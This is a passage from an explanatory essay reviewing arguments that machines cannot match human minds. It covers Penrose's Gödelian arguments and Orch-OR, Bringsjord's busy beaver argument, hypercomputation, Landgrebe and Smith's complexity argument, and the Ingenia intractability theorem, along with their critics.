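Logicians have tried to find out whether any exact version of the second argument works. In the argument, the mathematician makes statements about what he can prove, then applies "what I can prove is true" to those same statements. Without restrictions, such self-reference produces paradoxes like the liar paradox, "this sentence is false". Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, Truth, and Penrose's New Argument*, found that if the word "true" applies without restriction, Penrose's premises contradict each other whether or not mechanism is assumed. Restricting the word either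 breaks the argument or requires premises that a mechanist can reject.

Koellner's sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), uses a theory called DTK, in which statements about truth and provability can apply to one another but some have no determinate truth value. In DTK, Gödel's disjunction is provable, Penrose's argument is invalid, and neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted. Strengthening the principles about provability does not change this.

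In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, the philosophers Corradini and Galvan (2022) defended the two steps of Penrose's argument that Koellner rejects. Koellner had objected that the formulas in those steps are indeterminate. Corradini and Galvan argued that the formulas can be interpreted as being about arithmetic, and that this makes the steps legitimate. They still found the argument partly inconclusive, and in a second paper (2024) they wrote that its greatest difficulties lie in the unrestricted use of "true".

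The logician Johannes Stern proved in *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* (2018) that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. He also constructed a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds and the mind is not a machine, but he thought the result implausible because it depends on a pathological feature of the theory. Koellner quotes Gödel's hope that if someone could clear up such paradoxes, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine", but nobody has found a solution that provides one.

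### Mistakes, and an ideal that people approach

Penrose's premise that mathematicians' methods are sound seems to conflict with their record. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the mistake until 1890. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this example against *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose replied that such errors are correctable, and that his argument concerns what mathematicians could establish in principle. He warned that calling mathematical reasoning fundamentally unsound undermines the science that depends on it.

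This is a fair answer to the charge that mathematicians are unsound, but it shifts the argument from real mathematicians to an ideal. Penrose conceded that it might "seem not unreasonable" that real mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they aim at is not. He then asked how machines could recognise and approach a non-computable ideal. One answer is that they could correct their mistakes. A machine does this if it assumes that every program runs forever and drops the assumption for any program that stops. So the ability to approach a non-computable ideal is not evidence of a non-computable mind.

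Penrose made some errors of his own, which the logician Solomon Feferman listed in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* (1995). The most instructive is Penrose's claim that a consistent system stays consistent when one adds the statement of its own consistency. Take PA together with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is this system. But because the system includes PA, the statement that it is consistent implies that PA is consistent, which contradicts the false axiom. Someone who trusts a system only because it is consistent can therefore go wrong by adding the statement of its consistency, even though that seems an obvious next step.

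Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman agreed that the errors did not by themselves defeat the argument. Like Penrose, Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, since mathematicians find proofs through insight and inspiration, not by searching through every possible derivation. But he said that Penrose's argument "does nothing for me personally" to support that view. His observation about insight is true of people, but it does not show that machines must search blindly, and the AI systems that now find important proofs do not search that way.

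Krajewski also adapted his theorem about Lucas to Penrose, who could avoid the original version by replying only to sound machines, not to all consistent ones. The adapted version covers any mechanical method that answers every sound machine with a statement the machine cannot produce. The same proof, with soundness in place of consistency, shows that at least one of the method's answers is false. Penrose can escape only as Lucas could, by claiming a power of judgement that no machine has. The result is more embarrassing for Penrose than for Lucas, because Penrose's case depends on the claim that mathematicians' methods never lead to a falsehood.

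### Why Penrose needed new physics

Had Penrose's Gödelian arguments succeeded, they would have required new physics. A computer can in principle calculate what the equations of known physics imply, to any accuracy, and so could simulate a brain that obeyed them. The randomness in quantum theory would not change this, because Karel de Leeuw and three colleagues, including Claude Shannon, proved in 1956 that a machine with a source of random digits cannot reliably list any set of statements that an ordinary machine cannot list. Penrose therefore needed a process that is neither computable nor merely random. If people could use such a process to get results that no Turing machine can compute, they would be doing what computer scientists call hypercomputation.

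Penrose looked for it in the gap between quantum and everyday physics. According to quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. The Schrödinger equation describes how a superposition develops, and it never picks one of the states. When physicists make a measurement, though, they find only one. They disagree about whether this "collapse" is a physical event at all. Penrose thinks it is, and that gravity causes it. An object in two places at once would bend space and time in two different ways, and he argues that such a combination is unstable. It lasts for roughly

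τ ≈ ħ / E,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The greater the mass, the sooner the collapse. For a water droplet a thousandth of a millimetre in radius, in two places about its own width apart, the formula gives about a tenth of a second. For a droplet ten times as wide it gives about a millionth of a second.

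The idea that gravity causes quantum collapse does not by itself make physics non-computable. The physicist Lajos Diósi had proposed a very similar collapse in which chance alone picks the outcome. Penrose suggested that the outcome might instead follow a non-computable law, but he called his reasons "far from conclusive" and acknowledged that nobody has discovered the law. Even if experiments confirmed that gravity causes collapse, they would support Diósi's random version just as well.

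The missing law would also have to do more than solve the halting problem for ordinary computers. If physicists found a process that could do this, Penrose's reasoning would apply to machines that used it too, and would imply that mathematicians surpass them. Penrose accepted this, and said that the law must go beyond a whole series of ever more powerful imaginary machines. A critic could conclude from this that the argument proves too much, because it seems to count against almost any definite account of what mathematicians can do.

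### Collapse in the brain

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, read Penrose's first book and suggested where in the brain this collapse might happen. Cells contain microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that serve as a skeleton and as tracks for transport. They are built from a protein called tubulin. In the theory he and Penrose published in 1996, tubulin molecules in many neurons enter a joint superposition of different shapes. When enough mass is involved, the superposition collapses, and the resulting shapes affect the connections between neurons. Penrose and Hameroff called this orchestrated objective reduction, and identified each collapse with a moment of consciousness. By their estimate, a collapse after half a second would need about a billion tubulin molecules, and one after 25 milliseconds about 20 billion. Penrose expected the outcome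 of the collapse to be non-computable, not its timing.

Physicists doubted that a superposition could last that long in a brain. Every collision with a water molecule or an ion carries away information about which state the tubulin is in. This process, called decoherence, makes a superposition behave like an ordinary mixture of possibilities. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition in a microtubule would survive for about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas the brain processes usually linked to thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second.

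Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. He had assumed that the two superposed states were 24 nanometres apart, while the theory needs a separation closer to the width of an atomic nucleus. With this and other changes, they calculated that the superposition would last between 10 and 100 microseconds. The correction was reasonable, but the result was still at least 250 times short of 25 milliseconds. They proposed that ordered water, a surrounding gel and energy from the cell's metabolism might protect the superposition for longer, but nobody has shown this in a living brain. Hameroff and Penrose later allowed for much faster collapses, so the superposition would not have to last as long. By Penrose's formula, though, a faster collapse needs more tubulin in the superposition.

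Penrose acknowledged such difficulties. When the physicist Stanley Klein asked how a quantum state could spread across the gap from one neuron to the next, Penrose called this a fundamental problem for the theory.

### What experiments have tested

The most direct test of gravity-related collapse was done in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under 1,400 metres of rock. In Diósi's version of the theory, collapse gives particles small random jolts, which make charged particles give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues, including Diósi, monitored a germanium crystal for this radiation for about two months and published the result in 2020. They counted 576 photons in the relevant range of energies and expected about 506 from known sources. The simplest version of the model would have produced over a thousand times more radiation than this result allows, so they ruled it out.

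Penrose's own proposal survives because it gives a lifetime for a superposition but no equation for how the collapse unfolds, so it does not have to predict any radiation. That also makes it harder to test. In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani and colleagues, again including Diósi, applied the Gran Sasso limit to the theory of consciousness and judged the theory highly implausible if it relies on the simplest model of collapse.

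In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues used ultraviolet light to excite tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin, and measured how far the energy travelled in microtubules. It spread about 6.6 nanometres, which is further than the standard theory of such transfers predicted but less than the length of one tubulin unit. Two anaesthetics reduced the distance. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that tryptophan in microtubules re-emitted about 18% of the ultraviolet light it absorbed, compared with about 11% in separate tubulin units. They attributed the increase to a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together. Both experiments used purified protein, and neither involved a superposition of tubulin shapes or a collapse caused by gravity.

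In 2024, Sana Khan and colleagues at Wellesley College injected some rats with epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules. They then exposed the rats to the anaesthetic isoflurane at 4% and timed how long each took to lose the reflex that turns it upright. Rats given epothilone B took 69 seconds longer on average, a large effect. This is evidence that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia. It is much weaker evidence for quantum consciousness, because microtubules also carry materials around neurons and support their connections, so a drug that alters them could change the response to an anaesthetic through classical processes alone.

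None of these experiments tests whether anything in the brain is non-computable. It is hard to see how any experiment could do so directly, since every experiment yields a finite list of results, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued similarly against Penrose that everything a person ever says or does is finite, so some program would reproduce it. Penrose objected that a program storing answers to every possible question would be absurdly large, and that whoever wrote it would already have to know the right answers. He was right that such a program would explain nothing about how people think.

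Penrose agreed that nobody could detect non-computability by direct experiment, and he compared it with determinism. Physicists call Newton's physics deterministic because its equations are, and they trust those equations because the predictions they can test come true. Penrose suggested that physicists might likewise accept a new theory on ordinary evidence and then prove that it is non-computable. That would be good evidence, but no such theory exists yet. For now, the only support for non-computable physics in the brain comes from the Gödelian arguments, so the physics cannot make up for weaknesses in those arguments.

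### Penrose on current AI

*Shadows* contains a dialogue between an engineer and a brilliant robot mathematician, who goes mad after following the second argument to its conclusion. In 1996 Penrose explained that he had assumed such a robot only to refute the idea, and that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could hold such a fluent, intelligent-sounding conversation. He also expected that a computer without understanding would "eventually be found out" under careful enough questioning. He was wrong about fluency, since language models now converse at least as fluently as the robot, including about Gödel's theorem.

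Penrose has not changed his mind about the main point. In a 2025 interview with the channel This Is World, he again appealed to Gödel's theorem and argued that "artificial intelligence" is the wrong name because, in his view, intelligence requires consciousness and computers don't have it. If that is what the word means, then no achievement by a computer could show that it is intelligent, and Penrose is making an understanding claim much like Searle's. His Gödelian arguments are meant to establish the stronger claim that people can reach some mathematical results that no computer can. He has never named a P-sentence that mathematicians can prove and no computer can. No such example could exist, since a program can always print a proof that someone has already found.

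## Bringsjord, 2006: the busy beaver argument

Penrose never named a mathematical result that people can reach and computers cannot. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposed the values of the busy beaver function, an infinite sequence that no single program can produce in full. In 2006 he and seven colleagues argued that people can work out every value, given time.

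### The busy beaver function

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver function in 1962 as a very simple example of an uncomputable function. It concerns Turing machines that use only the symbols 0 and 1 and start on a tape filled with 0s. The number of states, n, measures the length of a machine's program, and for each n there are finitely many machines. Some run forever. Among those that halt, Σ(n) is the largest number of 1s left on the tape, and S(n) is the largest number of steps taken. With two states, for example, the best machine halts on its sixth step and leaves four 1s.

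Suppose a program could compute Σ(n) for every n. Someone could then build a Turing machine that writes n 1s, doubles them, uses the program to compute Σ(2n), and leaves one more 1 than that. Writing the n 1s takes n states, and the other steps take a fixed number of states, c. If n is greater than c, this machine has fewer than 2n states but leaves more 1s than any machine with 2n states can. That is impossible, so no such program exists.

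S(n) is uncomputable for a more direct reason. If an n-state machine is still running after S(n) steps, it will never halt, so a program that computed S would solve the halting problem. People have nevertheless proved the first few values of both functions:

| States | Most 1s, Σ(n) | Most steps, S(n) | Proof published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1962 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 | 1965 |
| 4 | 13 | 107 | 1983 |
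| 5 | 4,098 | 47,176,870 | 2024 |

### From one value to the next

*A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* (2006), the paper by Bringsjord and his colleagues, starts from a remark of Gödel's. Turing had assumed that a mind has only finitely many distinguishable states. Gödel objected that the number might be finite at each stage of a mind's development and still grow towards infinity. The paper tries to make this idea precise. Hertel (2020), in *Hypercomputing Minds*, restates its argument using two propositions:

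- [C] Every person is some Turing machine whose complexity, measured by its states and transitions, is at most k. This is the paper's version of mechanism.
- [A] If the human mind can compute Σ(n), it can eventually compute Σ(n + 1).

If [A] is true, [C] is false. People know Σ(1), so by [A] they can work out Σ(2), then Σ(3), and so on without end, which no Turing machine can do. The limit k is needed because each value of Σ has some program that prints it, so a mind that kept turning into a more complex machine might produce every value. But only finitely many machines have a complexity of k or less, and each gives the right value for only finitely many n, because Σ(n) eventually outgrows every computable function.

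It follows from [A] that [C] is false, so the dispute is about [A]. The abstract of *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* calls the argument "formidable, not conclusive".

The known values cannot refute mechanism, since a short program can store the list 1, 4, 6, 13, 4,098 and print it. A program can do the same with any finite list. The argument therefore works only if [A] holds for every n.

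It also has to mean that people can prove each value, not merely find it. A program can run all the n-state machines side by side and display the most 1s left by any machine that has halted so far. The display changes only finitely many times and eventually shows Σ(n), but the program has no way to detect when it has reached the final number. People were in a similar position with five states. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that leaves 4,098 1s after 47,176,870 steps. That was the right answer, but it took 35 years to prove that no other five-state machine leaves more.

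### How people settled the five-state case

In 2022 Tristan Stérin started an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, to find that proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how it succeeded. There are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never reach. Removing these duplicates left 181,385,789 machines. The collaborators then had to prove, for each of these that runs forever, that it never halts.

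They wrote programs called deciders, each of which can determine whether the machines in a large family halt. Checking the first 130 steps was enough for about 175 million machines, which had either halted or started to repeat themselves. Most of the other deciders search for a set of tape patterns that includes the starting tape and that the machine can never leave or halt in. Finding such a set proves that the machine runs forever.

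The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, so people had to write a separate proof for each. One of the thirteen falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. In spring 2024 an anonymous contributor called mxdys released a proof of the whole result, including these cases, in the proof assistant Coq. Coq can check it in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

The thirteen machines don't show that Bringsjord was right, because people outdid only the programs that the collaborators had written. A program that went through every possible Coq proof in order would eventually reach the same proof, although it would take far too long to be useful. So a machine can in principle find any value that people can prove in Coq. For [A] to be true, people would have to go beyond Coq and every other formal system.

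Hertel presented his earlier progress on the five-state case as "a tiny step towards validating" Bringsjord's argument. He had used software to find patterns in the tapes and prove by induction that 1,468,620 of the 1,676,482 machines still undecided never halt. A computer carried out these proofs, so they are odd evidence that humans have a power computers lack.

### Six states and the limits of set theory

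Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady published a proof of it twenty years later, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Both were wrong, which gives [A] some support. Blanchard and colleagues have now made the same prediction about six states, partly as a joke about the earlier ones, but they also have better reasons than Radó and Brady had.

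BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page maintained by the collaboration, listed 608 unsettled six-state machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. The best known is Antihydra. Start with 8 and keep multiplying by 3/2, rounding down, to get 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, the chance that it halts is less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. But nobody has a proof, and the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem about a similar sequence.

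The size of the numbers is another obstacle. One six-state machine is known to halt, but only after more steps than the value of a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). The number of levels in that tower is itself the value of a similar tower with 65,536 levels. Nobody could write Σ(6) out in ordinary digits. Someone might still describe it exactly with a formula, so its size doesn't refute [A], but it does show that [A] is about people with far more time and paper than any real person has.

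Knowing the values for machines with more states would also settle famous questions. A 25-state machine searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halts if it finds one. Anyone who knew S(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for that many steps. Every P-sentence (Penrose's term) has a machine like this, so anyone who could work out all the values of S could decide all such sentences.

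ZF, which is standard set theory without the axiom of choice, also cannot prove some values of S. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes machines that list every proof in ZF and halt if they find a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, such a machine never halts, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF cannot prove this. Assuming ZF is sound, it therefore cannot prove the value of S for machines of that size either, because it could then prove that the machine never halts by simulating it for that many steps. The first such machine, from May 2016, had 7,910 states. By 21 October 2026 the smallest known one had 215, and the people who made the latest reductions had used AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that 20 states would be enough. He later considered lowering his guess to 7, 8 or 9 in an exchange on his blog, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*.

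People may still be able to know S(215). Most mathematicians believe that ZF is consistent, and they can use stronger axioms. But every stronger formal system has a machine size for which it cannot prove the value of S, and adding axioms only raises that size. To keep finding S for larger machines, people would need an endless supply of new axioms and some way of knowing that each was true. Lucas similarly needed people to be able to recognise the consistency of any machine, and nobody has shown that they can.

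[A] therefore assumes most of what Bringsjord wants to prove. Together with the known values, it implies that people can solve the halting problem. Anyone who thinks that people are machines expects [A] to fail at some n, perhaps at six. Success with five values is very weak evidence that it never fails.

### Seeing that a machine will never halt

Owen Kellett, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, offered a more direct reason to think that people surpass machines at this task. His master's thesis, *A Multi-Faceted Attack on the Busy Beaver Problem* (2005), which Bringsjord supervised, studied a variant in which each instruction either writes a symbol or moves, but not both. His programs left 98 five-state machines undecided, and he classified these by looking at diagrams of their tapes. Some machines sweep back and forth, going a little further each time. Kellett argued that a trained observer can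 be certain at a glance that such a machine never halts, but may need hours or days to prove it. He concluded that visual reasoning is not symbol manipulation and goes beyond any Turing machine.

The delay shows that the observer didn't begin by consciously constructing a proof, but not that the brain did something non-computable, because a neural network can also recognise a pattern without producing a proof. Seeing a pattern is also less reliable than Kellett suggests, since a diagram of the first few thousand steps would not reveal a pattern that begins after 10⁵¹ steps.

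Kellett also defended Penrose against a 2003 criticism by Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen. They had noticed that Penrose's procedure A takes two numbers as input, but he includes it in a list of procedures that take only one. Kellett fixed this by adding a step that copies a single number. The fix works, but his version still has the problem that Putnam found in Lucas's argument, because the argument succeeds only if people know that A is never wrong.

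### Copeland and Davis on hypercomputation

If people could compute Σ(n) for every n, they would be hypercomputing. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who introduced the word "hypercomputation" with Diane Proudfoot in 1999, has defended the idea as coherent and worth investigating. He points out that Turing's 1936 analysis was about what a human clerk can calculate by following rules with pencil and paper. Turing argued that his machines can do anything such a clerk can do. It doesn't follow that they can do anything a physical process can do, and the brain might contain processes unlike the clerk's work. Turing later described a machine with an "oracle", which answers some uncomputable question in a single step. An oracle for S would let a machine solve the halting problem.

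The logician Martin Davis called hypercomputation a myth in 2004. De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues (2025), in *Martin Davis*, trace his view of computability to his teacher Emil Post, who had analysed mechanical calculation independently of Turing. Turing's analysis of a clerk calculating by hand relies on finiteness conditions. The clerk has finitely many states of mind, sees a limited number of symbols at once, changes a limited part of the page at each step, and must finish after finitely many steps. Davis objected that the proposed hypercomputers break such conditions. Some are neural networks whose connection strengths have infinitely many decimal places. If those digits contain the answers to an uncomputable problem, the network only gives back what its designer put in. It would also be impossible to confirm that a device was a hypercomputer from a finite list of its answers.

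Copeland is right that conditions on a clerk are not laws of physics, so Davis's objection doesn't prove that hypercomputation is impossible. But the objection shows how much an advocate of hypercomputation has to supply. Bringsjord and his colleagues accept this, writing that people who hypercompute must be capable of "infinitary information processing" in some real sense. They don't identify a process in the brain that could do it, whereas Penrose at least tried to.

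Kellett thought he had found hypercomputation outside the brain, in soap films. When two glass plates joined by pins are dipped in soapy water, a film forms that connects the pins, supposedly by the shortest possible network. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding that network. Kellett believed that no fast program exists and concluded that the soap must be hypercomputing. But the problem is computable, because a slow program can find the shortest network by checking every possible layout. Even if the soap always found the shortest network, it would only be faster than a computer, and in fact soap films often settle into longer ones.

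### Bringsjord's other arguments

Bringsjord has also argued from what people could do in principle. *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004), which he wrote with Konstantine Arkoudas, starts from the fact that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem. But one can imagine a person completing infinitely many steps in a finite time, for instance by taking half as long over each step as over the one before. It is therefore logically possible for a person to solve the halting problem, and Bringsjord and Arkoudas conclude that people are not Turing machines. However, a laptop speeding up in this way is just as easy to imagine. If the argument works, it also shows that laptops are not Turing machines, so it doesn't reveal any advantage people have over computers.

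Bringsjord still holds that people hypercompute. In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), he said that forecasts that AI will overtake people because hardware keeps getting faster reflect "some kind of fetish". That makes sense if he is right about hypercomputation, because a faster Turing machine can compute only what a slower one can. That year, Rapaport named him as the opponent in a planned debate book on whether AI will succeed.

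Bringsjord also appeals to people's ability to reason about the infinite, which he thinks ordinary computation cannot capture. But people reason about infinitely many things in proofs of finite length, which a computer can check. For example, the Coq proof for five states shows that more than 133 million machines each run forever.

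## Impossibility claims since 2022: complex systems, hard learning problems and trust

Lucas, Penrose and Bringsjord argued that people have a power that no program has. Some recent writers have argued that AI has limits without relying on such a power. They base their arguments on how hard it would be to build a human-like system, or on what its users would want it to be.

### A brain too complex to model

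Jobst Landgrebe, who runs a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, published a book in 2022 arguing that no machine will ever have general intelligence. The second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), keeps the core argument. In outline:

1. The only way to engineer a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
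2. To do that, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence.

By a complex system they mean more than one with many parts. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), who reviewed the first edition, lists the seven features they have in mind:

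- It changes as it goes along, gaining and losing elements.
- Its elements interact in different ways depending on what they are, as the proteins in a cell do.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in it together.
- Averaging over its possible states doesn't reveal which course it will take.
- A steady supply of energy keeps it from settling down.
- The boundary between it and its surroundings keeps shifting.
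- It is chaotic, so small differences at the start become large ones later.

In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the thing measured in about 20 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about ten days. Weather forecasters face a problem of this kind, and Landgrebe and Smith think anyone trying to model a brain would face a worse one.

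They present this as mathematically impossible, like solving the halting problem. Smith was slightly less absolute in the university's announcement of the first edition, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (University at Buffalo, 2022). He said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath."

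Although Landgrebe and Smith appeal to mathematics, this is an engineering claim. They also deny that the mind is any kind of machine, but their argument is about what human beings can model. If it is sound, nobody will ever design a machine with general intelligence, though the mind could still be a machine.

### Known mathematics and possible mathematics

Rapaport, who worked at the same university as Smith, replied to the book at length in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He says that "cannot" in step 4 could mean either that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems or that no possible mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second, stronger claim, but he finds that their evidence supports only the first. They write, for instance, that one cannot model the central nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics".

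Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from assuming that someone has modelled a brain, so their argument lacks the step that proves the halting problem unsolvable. To rule out a future mathematics that could model a brain, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say thought the necessary revolution impossible. Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton could have said the same about calculus.

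He is right that they haven't proved an impossibility. But a practical limit can last a very long time, and if emulating a brain were the only route to intelligence, such a limit might be enough to hold AI back. His more important objection is therefore to step 1. AI researchers want a system that does what intelligent people do, but not necessarily in the same way. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. People also differ in intelligence, so a machine only has to fall within the human range, and it can make mistakes, as people do.

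Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never assumed an emulation must be perfect, and that Rapaport was fascinated by the idea of perfection. In their view, people cannot model a complex system exactly enough for the model to be useful. Their example was a foraging parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem without trial and error. Nobody knows how to model what its brain does. They attributed this to the nature of human mathematics, which they think can capture regularities but not irregularities. Rapaport had asked what turbulence has to do with thinking, and they pointed out that blood flows turbulently through the vessels that supply the brain.

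This answers the complaint about perfection, but not the objection that engineers might not need to model a brain at all. Landgrebe and Smith hold that engineers can build something to meet a requirement only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave. Yet in the same replies they say that no mathematical model exists for how tyres slow a car by friction, and that engineers can rely on tests instead. AI companies similarly train a network, test what it does and train it further, without any theory that predicts its answers.

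Simon makes a related point about hurricanes. Forecasters can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that produce realistic hurricanes. Likewise, copying a particular person might require predicting that person's brain in detail, but building an intelligent machine requires only a system of the right general type. Chaos seems to matter little for building such a machine. Two copies of a brain that started out very slightly different would soon be thinking different thoughts, but both would still be intelligent.

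Simon also examined an argument from Landgrebe and Smith's earlier work, that people cope with complex surroundings but a machine could do so only with an adequate model of them. He replied that people cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes only with the help of rough approximations, if at all. Computers can use such approximations too, so either both can cope or neither can. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument fails when stated this way, but denied that their book depends on it.

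### What Landgrebe and Smith rule out

Landgrebe and Smith make testable claims in the book. They argue that machines will not master human language or social interaction, partly because nobody could collect enough examples to train a network to respond appropriately throughout a conversation. After a few exchanges, they say, a conversation could have taken more paths than there are stars in the galaxy.

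But there are also far more possible chess games than stars, and AlphaZero learned to play superbly after seeing a tiny fraction of those games. A network can respond well to a conversation it has never seen if it has learned something general from others. People must do this too, since nobody hears more than a few of all possible conversations. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, so this part of the argument has failed.

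Landgrebe and Smith did not think ChatGPT had changed anything, and the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* extends their arguments to language models. They call ChatGPT narrow AI because, in their view, it can respond only to prompts related to its training material. This claim can be tested, since a machine that regularly solved problems unlike any in its training material would refute it. They also say ChatGPT merely computes a likely series of symbols and doesn't know anything. The claim that it knows nothing is about understanding, and no performance could refute it.

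They also thought no machine could look after young children in a playground or silence a heckler with a witty reply. A language model can already attempt the witty reply in writing. Looking after the children still seems like a reasonable test that a machine could clearly pass or fail.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

Landgrebe and Smith doubted that anyone could collect enough data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, also critics of the industry, argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that an engineer would fail even with as much perfect data as she had time to use. They grant for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, then try to prove that learning to imitate it from examples is intractable, meaning that every possible method takes far too long once the problem gets large.

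Whether a problem is tractable or intractable depends on how fast the work grows with the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 40 trillion years on the same computer.

The engineer, called Dr. Ingenia, describes each situation s as a string of n zeros and ones, and each behaviour as another string. In every situation, some set Bₛ of all the possible behaviours B is human-like. Ingenia draws examples of situations paired with what a person did, and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She is looking for a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

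Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, that chance is 1%. The program has to beat this chance by a margin ε(n), which can be small and can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time, and she knows that a suitable program exists, so the conditions seem very generous.

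The *Ingenia Theorem* is that no tractable method solves this problem. Van Rooij and colleagues prove it by connecting Ingenia's task to a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara studied in 2022. Someone receives strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and has to find out whether a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

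Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard, although it sounds easy. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including many for which people have sought one for decades without success. Most experts believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method, and test the resulting program on new examples. If it beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no short program could have done so well. If she tried many times and never beat a coin toss, she could be almost sure that no perfect program existed. This would quickly solve Hirahara's puzzle, so if the puzzle has no fast solution, she has no fast learning method.

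van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys", which must behave wrongly in exponentially many situations however impressive they seem. Anyone who finds one very human-like, they write, is "not testing it critically enough". This is an engineering claim, and an unusually clear one, since they allow that a program for human thinking exists and deny only that anyone can find it by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

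### Human behaviour is not arbitrary data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap between the theorem and the conclusion. The informal description of Ingenia's task concerns examples of human behaviour, while the proof concerns any examples that a fast program could generate. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on Hirahara's labelled strings, which have nothing to do with people, and then Ingenia could not use it to solve the puzzle. The proof establishes only that no fast method learns every pattern that a short program could describe, which computer scientists already knew.

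To show that the reasoning is flawed, he replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the same reasoning would show that no practical method can learn to classify those photographs, yet researchers trained a network to do this well in 2012. The reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Hard problems often have easy cases. One NP-hard problem is to decide whether variables can each be set to "true" or "false" so that they satisfy every condition in a set. If each condition mentions only two variables, a fast method always solves it. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, observed that AI and other advances had delivered most of the benefits people would expect from fast methods for NP-hard problems, while cryptographic codes remained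 secure. Photographs and conversations are full of patterns, but cryptographers design codes to have none that an attacker can exploit.

A learning method can exploit such patterns if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to try some kinds of answer before others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet apply the same small filter across the whole picture, so once they can detect an edge in one corner, they can detect it anywhere. Children probably need far fewer examples than Ingenia is allowed to draw because evolution gave them suitable biases.

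Taken to an extreme, this point limits what any theorem of this kind can show. For any single pattern of behaviour, there is a very fast method that ignores the examples and prints the right program, which is already stored in it. Nobody knows how to write that method for human behaviour, but it must exist if the right program does, as van Rooij and colleagues assume. Their proof is about how hard it is for one method to handle a huge range of patterns, and human behaviour is only one of them.

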